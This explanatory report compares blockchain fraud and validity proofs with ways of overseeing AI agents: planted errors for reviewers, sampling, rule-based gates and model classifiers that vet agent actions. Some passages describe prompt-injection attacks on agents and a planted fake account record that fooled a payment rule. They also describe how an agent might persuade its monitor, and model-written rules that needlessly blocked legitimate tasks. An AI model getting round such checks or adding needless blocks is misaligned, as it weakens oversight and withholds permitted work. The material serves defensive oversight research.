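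Challengers do worse when transactions aren't ordered fairly. On most blockchains, people can pay to have their transaction processed earlier. Challengers who have already spent $100 finding the error will bid almost the full value of the reward for first place, which leaves the winner almost nothing to cover the $100. If the cheat runs the auction, an accomplice can outbid everyone, because the payment goes back to the cheat. Increasing the deposit doesn't solve either problem.

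Paying every valid challenger an equal share removes the advantage of being first. It isn't cheaper, because everyone now needs to recover both costs: αD ≥ N(c_init + c_proc). The same $5,000 covers only eight challengers at $600 each. But the guarantee no longer depends on who controls the queue. If c is the combined cost, φ is the share of challengers who are accomplices, and η is the share of the deposit that the cheat's side must lose, paying everyone works when:

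N·c / D ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − η) / φ

The table shows the smallest deposit that works if c is $600, four challengers are accomplices, and their side must lose at least 80%.

| Challengers | Share of the deposit paid out | Smallest deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | $12,000 |
| 15 | 75% | $12,000 |
| 20 | 100% | $12,000 |
| 25 | 100% | $15,000 |

With up to twenty challengers, the deposit depends only on the number of accomplices, because each additional honest challenger makes it safer to pay out a larger share. Beyond twenty, the share can't grow any further, and each additional challenger adds $600 to the deposit.

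Lee and colleagues require every honest challenger to break even, which is stricter than necessary because a rollup needs only one person willing to object, and that person may have money at stake in it. Their model also has a single round, whereas a dispute on Arbitrum can take dozens of moves. Their condition is too lenient in one respect, because it covers the cost of checking only when there is fraud to find, and a challenger also has to pay for the checks that find nothing.

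### Planted errors and attention tests

Adding errors on purpose can keep checkers interested. Truebit, a design for moving heavy computation off a blockchain, does this in about one task in a thousand. The person doing the task prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and locks in both before a random draw decides which to show. Checkers can't tell whether an error is deliberate until they have decided whether to object. Anyone who reports a planted error wins a jackpot, and the customer receives the right answer.

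Mamageishvili and Felten use the formula for the stable outcome to show that a checker will examine everything if the designer posts false results more often than C / (R + L). In the $1,000 example, that means planting more than one error per 1,000 results. A check costs $1, and the designer then pays out more than that per result on average, so planting errors is a way of paying for every check. Truebit's designers estimated that customers would have to pay an extra 500% to 5,000% of the cost of a task to fund its checking.

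A random attention test uses a penalty where Truebit uses a prize. In the version that Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes, the rollup occasionally picks one validator and asks for two numbers that combine to give the latest posted result. A validator that has kept up with the computation has them ready, and one that can't answer in time pays a fine. Skipping the work stops being worthwhile once the chance of a test in each period is at least:

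cost of checking × number of validators / fine

Lee assumes that checking costs about $0.139 per ten-minute period, or $600 a month. With ten validators and a fine of $498, the rollup has to run a test in about 0.28% of periods, or about once every two and a half days. Each validator is therefore tested about every 25 days. Over that time, a lazy validator saves about $498 in running costs, which it then loses to the fine.

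A cheat might prevent a test whenever it posts a false result. In Lee's model this makes no difference, because the tests on honest results are enough to keep validators working.

Both methods need somebody who knows the right answer. Zhao and colleagues note that planted errors work well for checkers who are honest but lazy, but are much harder to use when judging a checker's report takes a lot of work and no trusted party can do it.

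Paying for attention can also encourage one operator to register under many names. Anchuri and colleagues calculate that, unless the total reward shrinks as names are added, the number of separate operators can't exceed 1 + 2d/c, where c is the cost of running a computer and d is the cost of registering one more name on it. They put d at $0.91 an hour for Arbitrum One under default settings, which limits it to two operators. Requiring a longer proof for each name raises the limit to 29. Truebit halves each winner's prize for every additional winner, so somebody who objects under three names collects only three quarters of what one name would have earned.

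### What a lack of disputes shows

Real disputes on rollups are rare. Kroma, a smaller rollup, had its first successful challenge on its live network in April 2024 and published an announcement about it. Lee attributes the incident to a misconfigured virtual machine, the software that reruns the disputed computation.

A few years without a detected false claim don't show that the checking works, because Mamageishvili and Felten's model predicts such a record anyway. If one claim in 1.1 million is false and a rollup posts one claim an hour, the first false claim should take about 125 years to appear. The record would look the same if the checkers were alert, if nobody had tried to cheat, or if nobody was checking.

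They would also look the same if the dispute procedure were broken, because the fault would cause no trouble until somebody objected. L2BEAT reports that the procedure on Zora Network contains a placeholder where the program should be, so nobody can settle a dispute by running the computation, and users have to trust the approved operator who posts the results. It also reports that the dispute program for another rollup, Phala, would crash because a list it relies on leaves out the rollup's identification number.

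The developers of Optimism, whose software runs many rollups, assume that their dispute system contains bugs and keep other safeguards, including the power to cancel a dispute. According to Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system*, an audit in January 2026 found three cases in which a backup version of the system could reach a different result from the real chain. No rollup open to outside challengers was using that version as its main system, and the developers fixed the faults. The audit found these bugs before any dispute exposed them, which is a good reason to test a procedure that people rarely use.

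Lee's attention test wouldn't have found them, because it shows that a validator has followed the computation but not that the validator could complete a dispute.

### Reviewers who rarely find anything

A company that runs an AI agent usually appoints its reviewers and pays them the same whether or not they find anything. The agent has no deposit to lose. So neither of the payments in the rollup formulas exists here to keep people checking.

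On a rollup, more people cheat when checking lapses, which makes checking profitable again. But if the reviewer of an agent's emails stops reading them, the agent makes ordinary mistakes at the same rate as before, and the reviewer may have no reason to start reading again until somebody complains.

Skipping the work saves the reviewer time. If one email in 500 contains a serious error and each email takes five minutes to check, finding one error takes about 42 hours, a full working week, and most people would begin to skim.

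Even people who keep looking miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study in *Nature* by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures similar to X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts have the same problem. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. They reported in 2013 that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

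Reading an email is different from searching a picture, so these percentages may not apply to an agent's work. If they did, a better agent would still leave fewer errors undetected. If 10% of 1,000 documents contained errors and a reviewer missed 16% of those, 16 faulty documents would get through. If the agent's error rate fell to 1% and the reviewer's miss rate rose to 30%, three would get through. The reviewer's decline would cancel part of the improvement, so a company can't assume that a miss rate measured before a model upgrade will hold afterward.

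There is less evidence on how much AI-written work people review at all, especially after release. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a January 2026 report. It found that 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar benefits from that finding, although people are more likely to overstate their own diligence than to understate it. Developers who skip this check may intend to review the code later, but the survey doesn't show how many do.

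A company whose AI leaves file edits for later review, as Claude Code does, should find out how many of those edits anyone opens, and how soon.

### Testing a company's own reviewers

Planted errors are easier to use in a company than on a blockchain, because the company knows which errors it planted and everyone can accept its word. It could copy the training-day invitation, change the date to a wrong one, and add the copy to the review queue. The copy should exist only in the queue, since sending it would cause the harm that the review is meant to prevent. As in Truebit, the reviewer should learn soon afterwards which errors were deliberate.

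Prompt feedback seems to be important. In a 2007 paper, Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to make people more careful about rare targets failed. A short practice session with many targets and full feedback did work, and people kept up their performance for a while even when targets were rare again. The same experiments suggested that people had become more reluctant to report targets, not worse at seeing them. Encouraging them to report more will therefore also produce more false alarms, which somebody has to deal with.

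Planted errors also show how much the reviewer misses. If the company plants 20 and the reviewer finds 14, the catch rate is about 70%. If the same reviewer found seven real errors in that period, there were probably about ten. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The estimated catch rate will also be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so it is better to reuse mistakes the agent has made before than to invent new ones.

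A company can also use Lee's test, by occasionally asking a reviewer what date a particular invitation gave. A wrong answer suggests that the reviewer didn't read the invitation properly. But a reviewer could answer correctly without having compared the date with the hotel's confirmation, so the test can only supplement planted errors. The company should also practise the rest of the procedure now and then, from raising an objection to cancelling the booking, to find the kind of fault that L2BEAT found on Zora.

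Each item should have one named reviewer. Mamageishvili and Felten's twelve checkers looked less often because they had to share a reward. Colleagues who share a queue have a similar reason to look less often, since each can assume that somebody else will read the item.

### How much to review

Reviewing everything is often too expensive, and a reviewer with a smaller pile may read it more carefully. Suppose the company picks a random fraction s of the agent's actions for late review, and n of the actions contain errors. If the company picks each action independently and the reviewer recognises every error, the chance of catching at least one is:

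1 − (1 − s)^n

| Share reviewed | 1 error | 5 errors | 10 errors | 30 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |

If a reviewer misses 30% of errors, having them review 10% of actions is only as effective as having a perfect reviewer check 7%. The chance of catching at least one of ten errors falls from 65% to 52%. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would need to review about 37% of actions with this reviewer, compared with about 26% with a perfect one.

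Sampling can reveal mistakes that an agent keeps making, but it often misses a single bad action. A 10% sample will miss one leaked salary list nine times out of ten. Where a program can do the check, the company can run it on every action and use sampling only for matters that need a person's judgement.

The formula stops working if the choices aren't independent. Suppose the agent copies a wrong date into forty documents, all in the same project. If the company reviews a random 10% of all documents, the chance that it reviews at least one of the forty is over 98%. If it instead picks one project in ten at random and reviews every document in those projects, the chance is only 10%.

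The company should pick the sample after the agent has acted, so that nothing in the task can reveal which actions somebody will read. It should also review the sample promptly. With a monthly random sample, the company can measure how often the agent books the wrong room, but it will be too late to cancel most of those bookings.

Even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 randomly chosen actions, the true error rate could be about 1%, or about 1.4% if the reviewer misses 30% of errors. At those rates, an agent that takes 200 actions in an afternoon would make two or three mistakes in that time.

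When the reviewer finds an error, most of the others remain. With ten errors and a 10% sample, the company catches only one on average. If that error is a wrong date, the company still has to trace what else came from the same schedule.

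## Proving a result before accepting it

A validity rollup requires a proof with every result, so it doesn't depend on reviewers staying alert. The main chain can check every proof because checking takes little work. Producing a proof takes far more work, and the software for either task can have bugs.

### How a validity proof works

Suppose a bookkeeper has added up 1,024 invoices and wants to convince a referee that the total is right. In an optimistic system, a second bookkeeper would have to repeat the sum and object if it came out differently. With a validity proof, the first bookkeeper can convince the referee alone:

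1. The bookkeeper turns the sum into equations. Each running total must equal the previous one plus the next invoice, which gives 1,024 equations. For a rollup, the equations describe what a processor reads, calculates and writes at each step.
2. The bookkeeper locks in the trace, which is the complete list of running totals, by publishing a fingerprint of it. Nobody can change the list afterwards without changing the fingerprint.
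3. The referee asks a random question about the trace.
4. The bookkeeper answers, with evidence that the answer matches the fingerprint.
5. The referee checks the answer against the equations.

Asking about a few of the running totals wouldn't be enough. If one of 1,024 equations were broken, checking twenty at random would miss it 98% of the time. So the prover (the person or computer making the proof) has to turn the trace into a polynomial, a curve that passes through every value on the list. The referee can then ask about points far beyond the end of the list.

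Changing one value in a list to a false one changes the curve through the values almost everywhere. For example, the values 2, 4 and 6 at positions 1, 2 and 3 lie on a straight line. If a cheat changes the 6 to a 7, the simplest curve through the new values meets that line only at positions 1 and 2. At position 50, the line is at 100 and the curve is at 1,276.

The referee tests all the equations at once by checking that

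C(x) = Z(x) × Q(x)

at a random point x. C(x) measures how far step x departs from the rules, so it is zero at every step that follows them. Z(x) is (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 1,024), which is zero at every step. Q(x) is another polynomial, which the prover supplies. If every step followed the rules, there is a Q that makes the two sides equal everywhere. If a single step broke them, no such Q exists, and the two sides can agree at a few thousand points at most. With about 3 × 10^38 points to choose from, the chance that a false trace passes is less than one in 10^34. A separate test makes sure that the polynomials are no more complicated than the length of the trace allows, since a complicated enough curve could pass through anything.

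A blockchain can't exchange messages back and forth with the prover, so real systems calculate the random point from everything the prover has locked in and the result it claims. Sheoran and Wik explain this step, called the Fiat-Shamir transform, in *Unfaithful claims*. If the prover changes anything it locked in or claimed, the random point changes too, so it can't design a false trace to suit the point.

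StarkWare points out that the proof stays small because its size grows with a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. If that power were two, going from 1,024 steps to 1.1 trillion would make the proof only sixteen times as large. Many of these proofs can also hide the trace, which is why people call them zero-knowledge proofs, but a rollup mainly needs them to be short.

### What a proof costs to make

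Proving has become much faster. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) reported for the Ethereum Foundation that the time to prove an Ethereum block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and the cost by a factor of 45. According to Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1*, the company's prover now handles 99.7% of Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds on 16 high-end graphics cards. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, so a prover at that speed can keep up.

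Cryptonewz reports that the foundation's target for such a prover allows for hardware that costs about $100,000 and draws 10 kilowatts. If one machine ran nonstop for three years and electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, proving 7.9 million blocks would cost about $139,000 in total, or roughly 2 cents a block. A real operator would also have to pay for staff, spare machines and checking each proof on Ethereum.

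StarkWare estimates that its provers do about 100 times as much work as the original computation, although people often quote a figure of 10,000. It argues that optimistic rollups require no less work, because they need about 100 validators who each repeat the computation. But an optimistic rollup is safe with one honest validator. If users are satisfied that at least one of twelve validators is honest, having all twelve repeat the computation takes about an eighth as much work as proving it.

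### Base's move from disputes to proofs

In October 2024, Base introduced fault proofs, which let anyone post a claim about the rollup's state and anyone else challenge it. Base later said that a dispute could take dozens of transactions and, if carried to the end, require hundreds of ether in bonds. It also said that the contract that settled disputes was hard to maintain because it had to emulate an entire processor.

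With the Azul upgrade in May 2026, Base began to require a proof for every claim. It accepts zero-knowledge proofs, which anyone can make with Succinct's SP1 software, and proofs from a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that runs a program and signs the result. These hardware proofs are cheap, but users have to trust the chip maker or cloud provider, and people with physical access to the chip have found ways to attack it. Base sees hardware proofs as a stopgap until it trusts zero-knowledge proofs enough to rely on those alone.

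| From | What a claim needs | Ordinary delay | Delay with both proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | No proof unless somebody challenges it | 7 days | Not available |
| 28 May 2026 (Azul) | A hardware or zero-knowledge proof | 7 days | 1 day |
| 25 June 2026 (Beryl) | A hardware or zero-knowledge proof | 5 days | 1 day |

The dates of the two upgrades come from Base's upgrade list.

Few withdrawals take the one-day route because generating the zero-knowledge proof is costly, according to The Block's *Base targets June 25 mainnet launch for Beryl upgrade* (2026). Base's operator normally gets a hardware proof for each claim, and someone has to pay for the zero-knowledge proof in addition.

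Most users have little reason to pay for an extra proof. If money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, receiving $10 million four days early is worth about $5,500, and receiving $10,000 early is worth about $5.50. One extra proof speeds up every withdrawal that depends on the same claim, so each user would prefer somebody else to buy it. Many users have also already taken their money out through a fast bridge. Cheaper proofs would make paying more worthwhile, but Base expects the work of proving its blocks to grow as the chain does.

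Under the old system, the ordinary delay gave challengers time to complete a long dispute, even if somebody was blocking their transactions. Every claim now comes with a proof, so a false claim can get through only if a prover is faulty. The Block reports that the delay now provides time to detect and disable such a prover. Base says this is why it can keep shortening the delay.

### Catching a prover that contradicts itself

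Suppose a bug lets somebody prove that an account holds $1 million when it holds $10. The contract on Ethereum can't detect the false claim from the proof alone, because the proof passes. But an honest party can use the same prover to prove the true balance. A sound system can't produce both proofs, so the contract can detect that the prover is faulty even if it can't tell which proof is false.

Under Base's specification, when somebody submits a proof that contradicts an earlier one of the same kind, the contracts automatically withdraw the earlier proof and reject every later proof of that kind until an upgrade. To reduce the work of proving a contradiction, each claim includes checkpoints at regular intervals, and a challenger has to prove only the stretch leading to one wrong checkpoint.

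If a zero-knowledge proof contradicts a claim backed only by hardware, the zero-knowledge proof takes precedence. That could be dangerous if the zero-knowledge prover is faulty, so the contracts allow seven days from the challenge for someone to contradict it.

The stop still works only if someone notices the false claim and pays for a second proof within five days. The verifier's dilemma therefore remains, although a cheat now needs both a bug and an inattentive checker.

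Using two kinds of prover helps only if they fail for different reasons. The Block notes that since Azul, Base has had a single execution client, the program that works out what each transaction does. If both provers use that program's code, a mistake in it could lead them to the same wrong result. Their results would not contradict each other, and the claim would qualify for the one-day route.

### Bugs in provers and verifiers

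Faulty proof systems are common enough to justify these precautions. On 3 November 2026, Scroll, a validity rollup, received a report of a flaw in the Ethereum program that verifies its proofs. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) describes how an attacker could have withdrawn money by reusing a valid proof with a different claim. Scroll registered a repaired verifier on 10 November and said that nobody had exploited the flaw.

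One reason nobody did may be that Scroll normally accepts proofs only from approved provers. Anyone else would have had to wait for an emergency mode that opens after seven days without a finalised result, and the mode never opened. Scroll (2025) said the same restriction had limited the danger of an earlier bug, and that it planned to add a second proof system before letting anyone become a prover. This protection works, but it makes users rely on the operator, which the proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

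Sheoran and Wik found the same kind of mistake in six proof systems (Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64). Each system calculated its random question without including part of the claim or proof that the verifier later relied on. A cheat could therefore choose that part after seeing the question. The researchers could use this to "prove" false statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. The developers fixed the six systems between October 2025 and March 2026.

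Six teams probably made the same mistake because of how researchers describe these methods. Academic papers usually describe a live exchange in which the verifier picks its questions at random. Software replaces that random choice with a calculation, and the papers often don't explain how developers should decide what goes into it.

EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that SP1, the prover Base uses, had a flaw too: one of its verifiers could have approved a proof of a false computation. Base checks its proofs by a different route from the one in the advisory, using a contract on Ethereum. Succinct advertises that it has formally verified all 62 of the prover's core processor instructions, meaning that mathematical proofs cover how the prover handles them. The flaw was in a different part of the software, so a company that buys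 a "formally verified" system should ask which parts the verification covers.

AI models are now finding such bugs. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their AI auditor found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, another proof system, and produced a small working demonstration of it. People then confirmed the flaw and arranged the repair. Developers can run these tools before release, but attackers can run them too, so an old bug is less likely to stay hidden.

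Some bugs block correct results instead of letting wrong ones through. In February 2026, Scroll fixed a bug in which a missing check could have made its prover disagree with the computer that processes transactions. Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (2026) explains that Scroll couldn't have finalised the result if the two had disagreed. Such a false rejection can freeze everyone's withdrawals. On Scroll, a seven-day freeze would also open the emergency mode, so a bug that only causes delay could expose a more serious bug in the verifier.

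Finally, the mathematics may be weaker than the designers thought. Kadianakis warns that many systems depend on unproven assumptions, some of which researchers have since disproved. A system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which makes a forgery about a million times easier. In December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash, and it urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. The foundation said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Careful programming can't protect a proof system from weak mathematics, which is a good reason to pair the system with a different kind of proof.

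Replacing a verifier is now routine. ZKsync, another validity rollup, replaced its verifier after a similar flaw without losing funds or interrupting users, according to ZK Nation's *Incident Report*. But Scroll's repair took a week, longer than Base's ordinary delay, so it makes sense for Base to stop a faulty prover automatically and leave the repair for later.

### Proving a claim only after a challenge

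If false claims are rare, a rollup can save money by asking for a proof only when somebody objects. Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game* specifies such a design:

1. A proposer posts a claim with a bond.
2. Anyone can challenge it before a deadline by posting another bond. If nobody does, the claim stands.
3. After a challenge, anyone can submit a zero-knowledge proof of the claim before a second deadline.
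4. If a valid proof arrives in time, the proposer wins. Otherwise, the challenger wins.

On 3 December 2026, Optimism released software for zero-knowledge dispute proofs. According to Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026), the software posts claims and orders a proof from a network of provers if somebody challenges one. It defends only its operator's own claims, and a separate tool challenges other people's. An operator can also pay for a proof of every claim. The release doesn't show that withdrawals from Optimism's main rollup have changed.

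If a proof costs $100 and somebody challenges one claim in 1,000, proofs cost an average of 10 cents per claim. A dispute also needs only one proof, while Arbitrum's procedure can take dozens of moves. But users still have to wait in case somebody challenges a claim.

The challenger doesn't have to show what is wrong with a claim, so a malicious one could force the proposer to pay for proofs of honest claims. The challenger's bond should therefore be large enough to cover the cost of a proof. The design also assumes that a prover can prove every true claim before the deadline. If a bug like Scroll's in February made a true claim impossible to prove, the honest proposer would lose the challenge.

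A company can use the same arrangement without cryptography. Suppose an agent refunds a customer for a lost parcel by issuing a credit that can't be spent for a week. The refund goes through unless a colleague questions it, in which case the team running the agent has two days to produce the courier's record of the loss, or the company cancels the credit. The team therefore gathers evidence only for the few refunds that look suspicious.

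### What a proof covers

Even a perfect proof system would accept the payment to the forged caterer's account. The company authorised the transfer, it had enough money, and the amounts balance afterwards. A validity proof establishes that a computation followed its rules, and the rollup has no rule requiring the recipient to be a real caterer.

The rules can also contain mistakes. Google and its co-authors published zero-knowledge proofs of how much computation and memory certain quantum circuits would need. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) then presented a proof of better figures on every measure. The security company had exploited bugs in Google's code rather than discovered a better circuit, and the proof system certified the result anyway. Google has fixed the code, and its scientific claims still hold. Anyone who accepts a proof therefore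 has to trust the program behind it as well as the mathematics.

The same is true of the program's inputs. To catch a date copied from an outdated schedule, the company would have to ask for a stronger proof, such as one showing that the date matches a confirmation the hotel has digitally signed.

### Proving which model produced an answer

A customer who pays for a large AI model can't easily tell whether the provider has substituted a smaller one. Zero-knowledge machine learning addresses this by treating the model as the program. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and attaches a proof that this model produced this output from this input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

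Optimistic machine learning leaves out the proof unless someone disputes the answer. The provider posts the answer, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the computation and object. *Verde* and *TAO*, the systems that narrow a dispute to a single operation, both work this way.

The zero-knowledge version is much slower. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. A graphics card runs an ordinary pass through a model that size in about a second at most, so the proof probably took hundreds of times as long. If proofs for language models had since sped up as much as Ethereum proofs have become cheaper, the same proof would now take about twenty seconds. That estimate may be too optimistic, because much of the progress on Ethereum proofs came from tuning provers for Ethereum's own computations.

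The table gives rough costs for a model call that normally costs one cent. It assumes that making results repeatable adds 60% to the cost, based on Verde's slowdown for a small language model, and that proving takes about 100 times the original work, based on StarkWare's estimate. That estimate is for other kinds of computation, so the table also includes a case where proving takes about 1,000 times the original work.

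| Method | One call | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $0.01 | $2 |
| Optimistic, checker repeats a random tenth | $0.018 | $3.50 |
| Optimistic, checker repeats everything | $0.032 | $6.40 |
| Zero-knowledge proof at 100 times the work | about $1 | about $200 |
| Zero-knowledge proof at 1,000 times the work | about $10 | about $2,000 |

At these prices, optimistic checking is the better choice for most office work, provided the checker can get a copy of the model. This rules out many commercial models, whose makers keep the weights secret. For those models, trusted hardware is probably the most practical option. Some of Nvidia's graphics cards can run a model in a sealed environment and sign a statement of what ran. Base's experience suggests that people will choose this cheaper proof when they have to pay for the other kind themselves.

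A zero-knowledge proof may also cover a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Proof systems work with whole numbers, but language models usually calculate with fractions, so the provider has to round the weights and intermediate results. The rounded model will usually give the same answer, but the customer should test it separately before assuming it performs as well.

None of these methods would stop the salary email. Even if a hidden instruction in one of the agent's files had caused the mistake, the proof would still be correct, because the model did process that file and produce that email. The record would help afterwards, since the provider couldn't deny which model had run or what input it had received.

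Proving that the action passed a gate is more useful for safety than proving the model's computation, and it takes much less computation. A 13-billion-parameter model performs about 26 billion arithmetic operations for every token it produces. Checking that a payment is under £100 and goes to an approved supplier takes a few thousand processor steps at most, even with a long list of suppliers. The check is the same regardless of which model proposed the payment or why.

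A company that runs its own gate doesn't need a proof, because it can apply the rule itself. A proof is useful when someone else has to rely on the gate without seeing everything it checked. For instance, a client whose money the agent spends could demand a proof that every payment went to an approved supplier, while the company keeps its supplier list private. The client would still have to agree to the rule and trust whoever approved the suppliers.

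## Checking irreversible AI actions before they run

A proof that every payment passed a gate is only as useful as the check the gate applies. That check matters most for irreversible actions, such as emailing the salary list. To check an action, a company can have a program apply a fixed rule, have an AI model judge it, or ask a person.

### Turning a written policy into a rule

Suppose the company's policy says that payments over $500 may go only to suppliers already on file. Before a program can apply it, somebody has to answer some questions that the wording leaves open:

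- Does the limit apply to each payment, or to everything the supplier receives in a month?
- Does the supplier's name have to match the file, or the account number?
- Is a supplier "already on file" if the agent added it five minutes ago?

The company decides that the limit applies to each payment, that the account number has to match, and that the account must have been on file when the task began. Every payment then has to meet this condition:

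x > 500 → onfile(a, t₀)

Here x is the amount in dollars, a is the account number, and t₀ is the time the task began. The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true too.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for enforcing conditions like this one. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the checks to run and the response. In their example, an agent has to ask its user before transferring money to anyone who isn't a verified family member. In the same format, the company's rule would be:

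```
rule @large_payment
trigger
  Payment
check
  amount_over_500
  !account_on_file_at_start
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If both checks are true, the agent must wait for a person to decide. A programmer writes each check as a short function. The second check looks up the account in a copy of the supplier list saved at the start of the task. AgentSpec can also stop the agent, run a preset action instead, or have a model reconsider the step.

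It is worth trying the rule on a few payments before using it.

| Proposed payment | Result |
|---|---|
| $900 to the caterer's account on file | Goes ahead |
| $900 to the caterer at a new account number | A person decides |
| $450 to an unknown account | Goes ahead |
| $450 to the same unknown account an hour later | Goes ahead |

The last two rows show a problem with the policy. Thirty lunches cost $450, so a forged catering invoice for that amount would fall under the $500 exemption and be paid. A limit on the monthly total would stop the second payment but not the first. In the earlier cost example, checking first was worthwhile once an unrecoverable loss could exceed $132, and looking up an account number costs far less than that example's check. The company should probably drop the exemption and have a person look at every payment to a new account.

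### How well fixed rules work

Rules work well against dangers that people have foreseen. Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky code and gave a coding agent 750 requests designed to produce it. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs they didn't flag, 58 belonged to two categories where the agent hadn't produced the requested flaw. The rules flagged about 91% of the programs outside those two categories. The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because those programs were harmless.

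For an agent controlling a robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took less than three milliseconds on average. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so these results don't show how the rules would handle new risks.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five general rules that were not tailored to the task. Each rule required approval before one kind of action: deleting something, turning off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. A monitoring program applied the rules while replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which some emails and files contain malicious instructions, and from STAC, a set of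 attacks whose steps look harmless individually.

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, mainly because an AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again. No run can contain an approval, so in practice the rules flagged every action of the listed kinds. On banking tasks, where the agent's job is to move money, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

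Kekatos and colleagues consider 29.3% too high for a gate and suggest using such rules to pick out runs for people to review. The rules might do better with an agent that asks permission. In 52.5% of a set of recorded customer-service runs where the policy required confirmation, the user gave permission before the agent made a change.

A more specific rule did better by flagging a transfer only if the account had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data, which is close to the company's "already on file". On banking tasks, it flagged 24% of harmless runs, while a rule that flagged every transfer flagged 44%. The share of successful attacks detected also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but false alarms also fell when the researchers pooled 700 runs from many models.

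The rule depends on where the account data comes from. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account record, 94% of the transfers the rule had flagged passed. They fixed this by making the rule accept an account number only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the fix didn't change how many attacks or harmless runs the rule flagged. The company can avoid the problem more simply by having the gate read the supplier list directly and not letting the agent edit it.

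### Letting a model write the rules

A company with a forty-page policy may not want to write every rule by hand. Models can draft the rules, but they make mistakes, and a gate will enforce those mistakes literally. The rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for AgentSpec caught 87% of the risky code, but some protected only the files named in the examples. One rule for a robot banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

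*NOMOS* has a model extract rules from a policy document and then checks them with an ordinary program. In one case, the policy required authenticating the user before any action. The model's rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past authentication. The checking program looks for such deadlocks and for rules that use information the tool doesn't receive. It repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline's customer service and 13% of those for a shop's.

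A rule can pass these checks and still stop legitimate work. *NOMOS* therefore replays the rules over old conversations in which an agent completed its task correctly. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool. A company can likewise test its payment rule by running it over last year's payments and checking which legitimate ones it would have stopped.

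In simulated airline conversations, 66.3% of the changes an agent made without a gate broke the policy, compared with 2.6% with one. The agent completed at least as many tasks with the gate as without it. The 66.3% figure falls to 36.8% if one reads the policy's confirmation requirement as letting a single "yes" from the customer cover several changes.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate reduced the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to zero. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks that difference is uncertain. The gate blocked one task because it involved paying a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. A company would have the same problem with every new supplier's first invoice, which is a good reason to send such payments to a person for review instead of blocking them. In eight of 288 attacks, the agent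 sent money to the wrong account among those it had paid before, which the policy allowed.

### Having a model judge the action

Some harms can't be expressed as amounts and account numbers. Kekatos and colleagues' general rules caught only 23.6% of the unsafe cases in a collection of agent records where most of those cases involved things like bad advice or private information. A model can read an email and judge whether it reveals something confidential.

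As Anthropic explains, the classifier that checks actions in Claude Code's automatic mode receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Leaving these out prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps out malicious instructions hidden in a web page. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

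Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what happens when Codex needs to exceed those limits, for instance to edit a file outside the sandbox or open a new website. A separate reviewer agent reads the request along with the earlier messages and tool results, and decides whether to allow it. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user. Codex can't use a workaround to get the same result, and three refusals in a row interrupt its work. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

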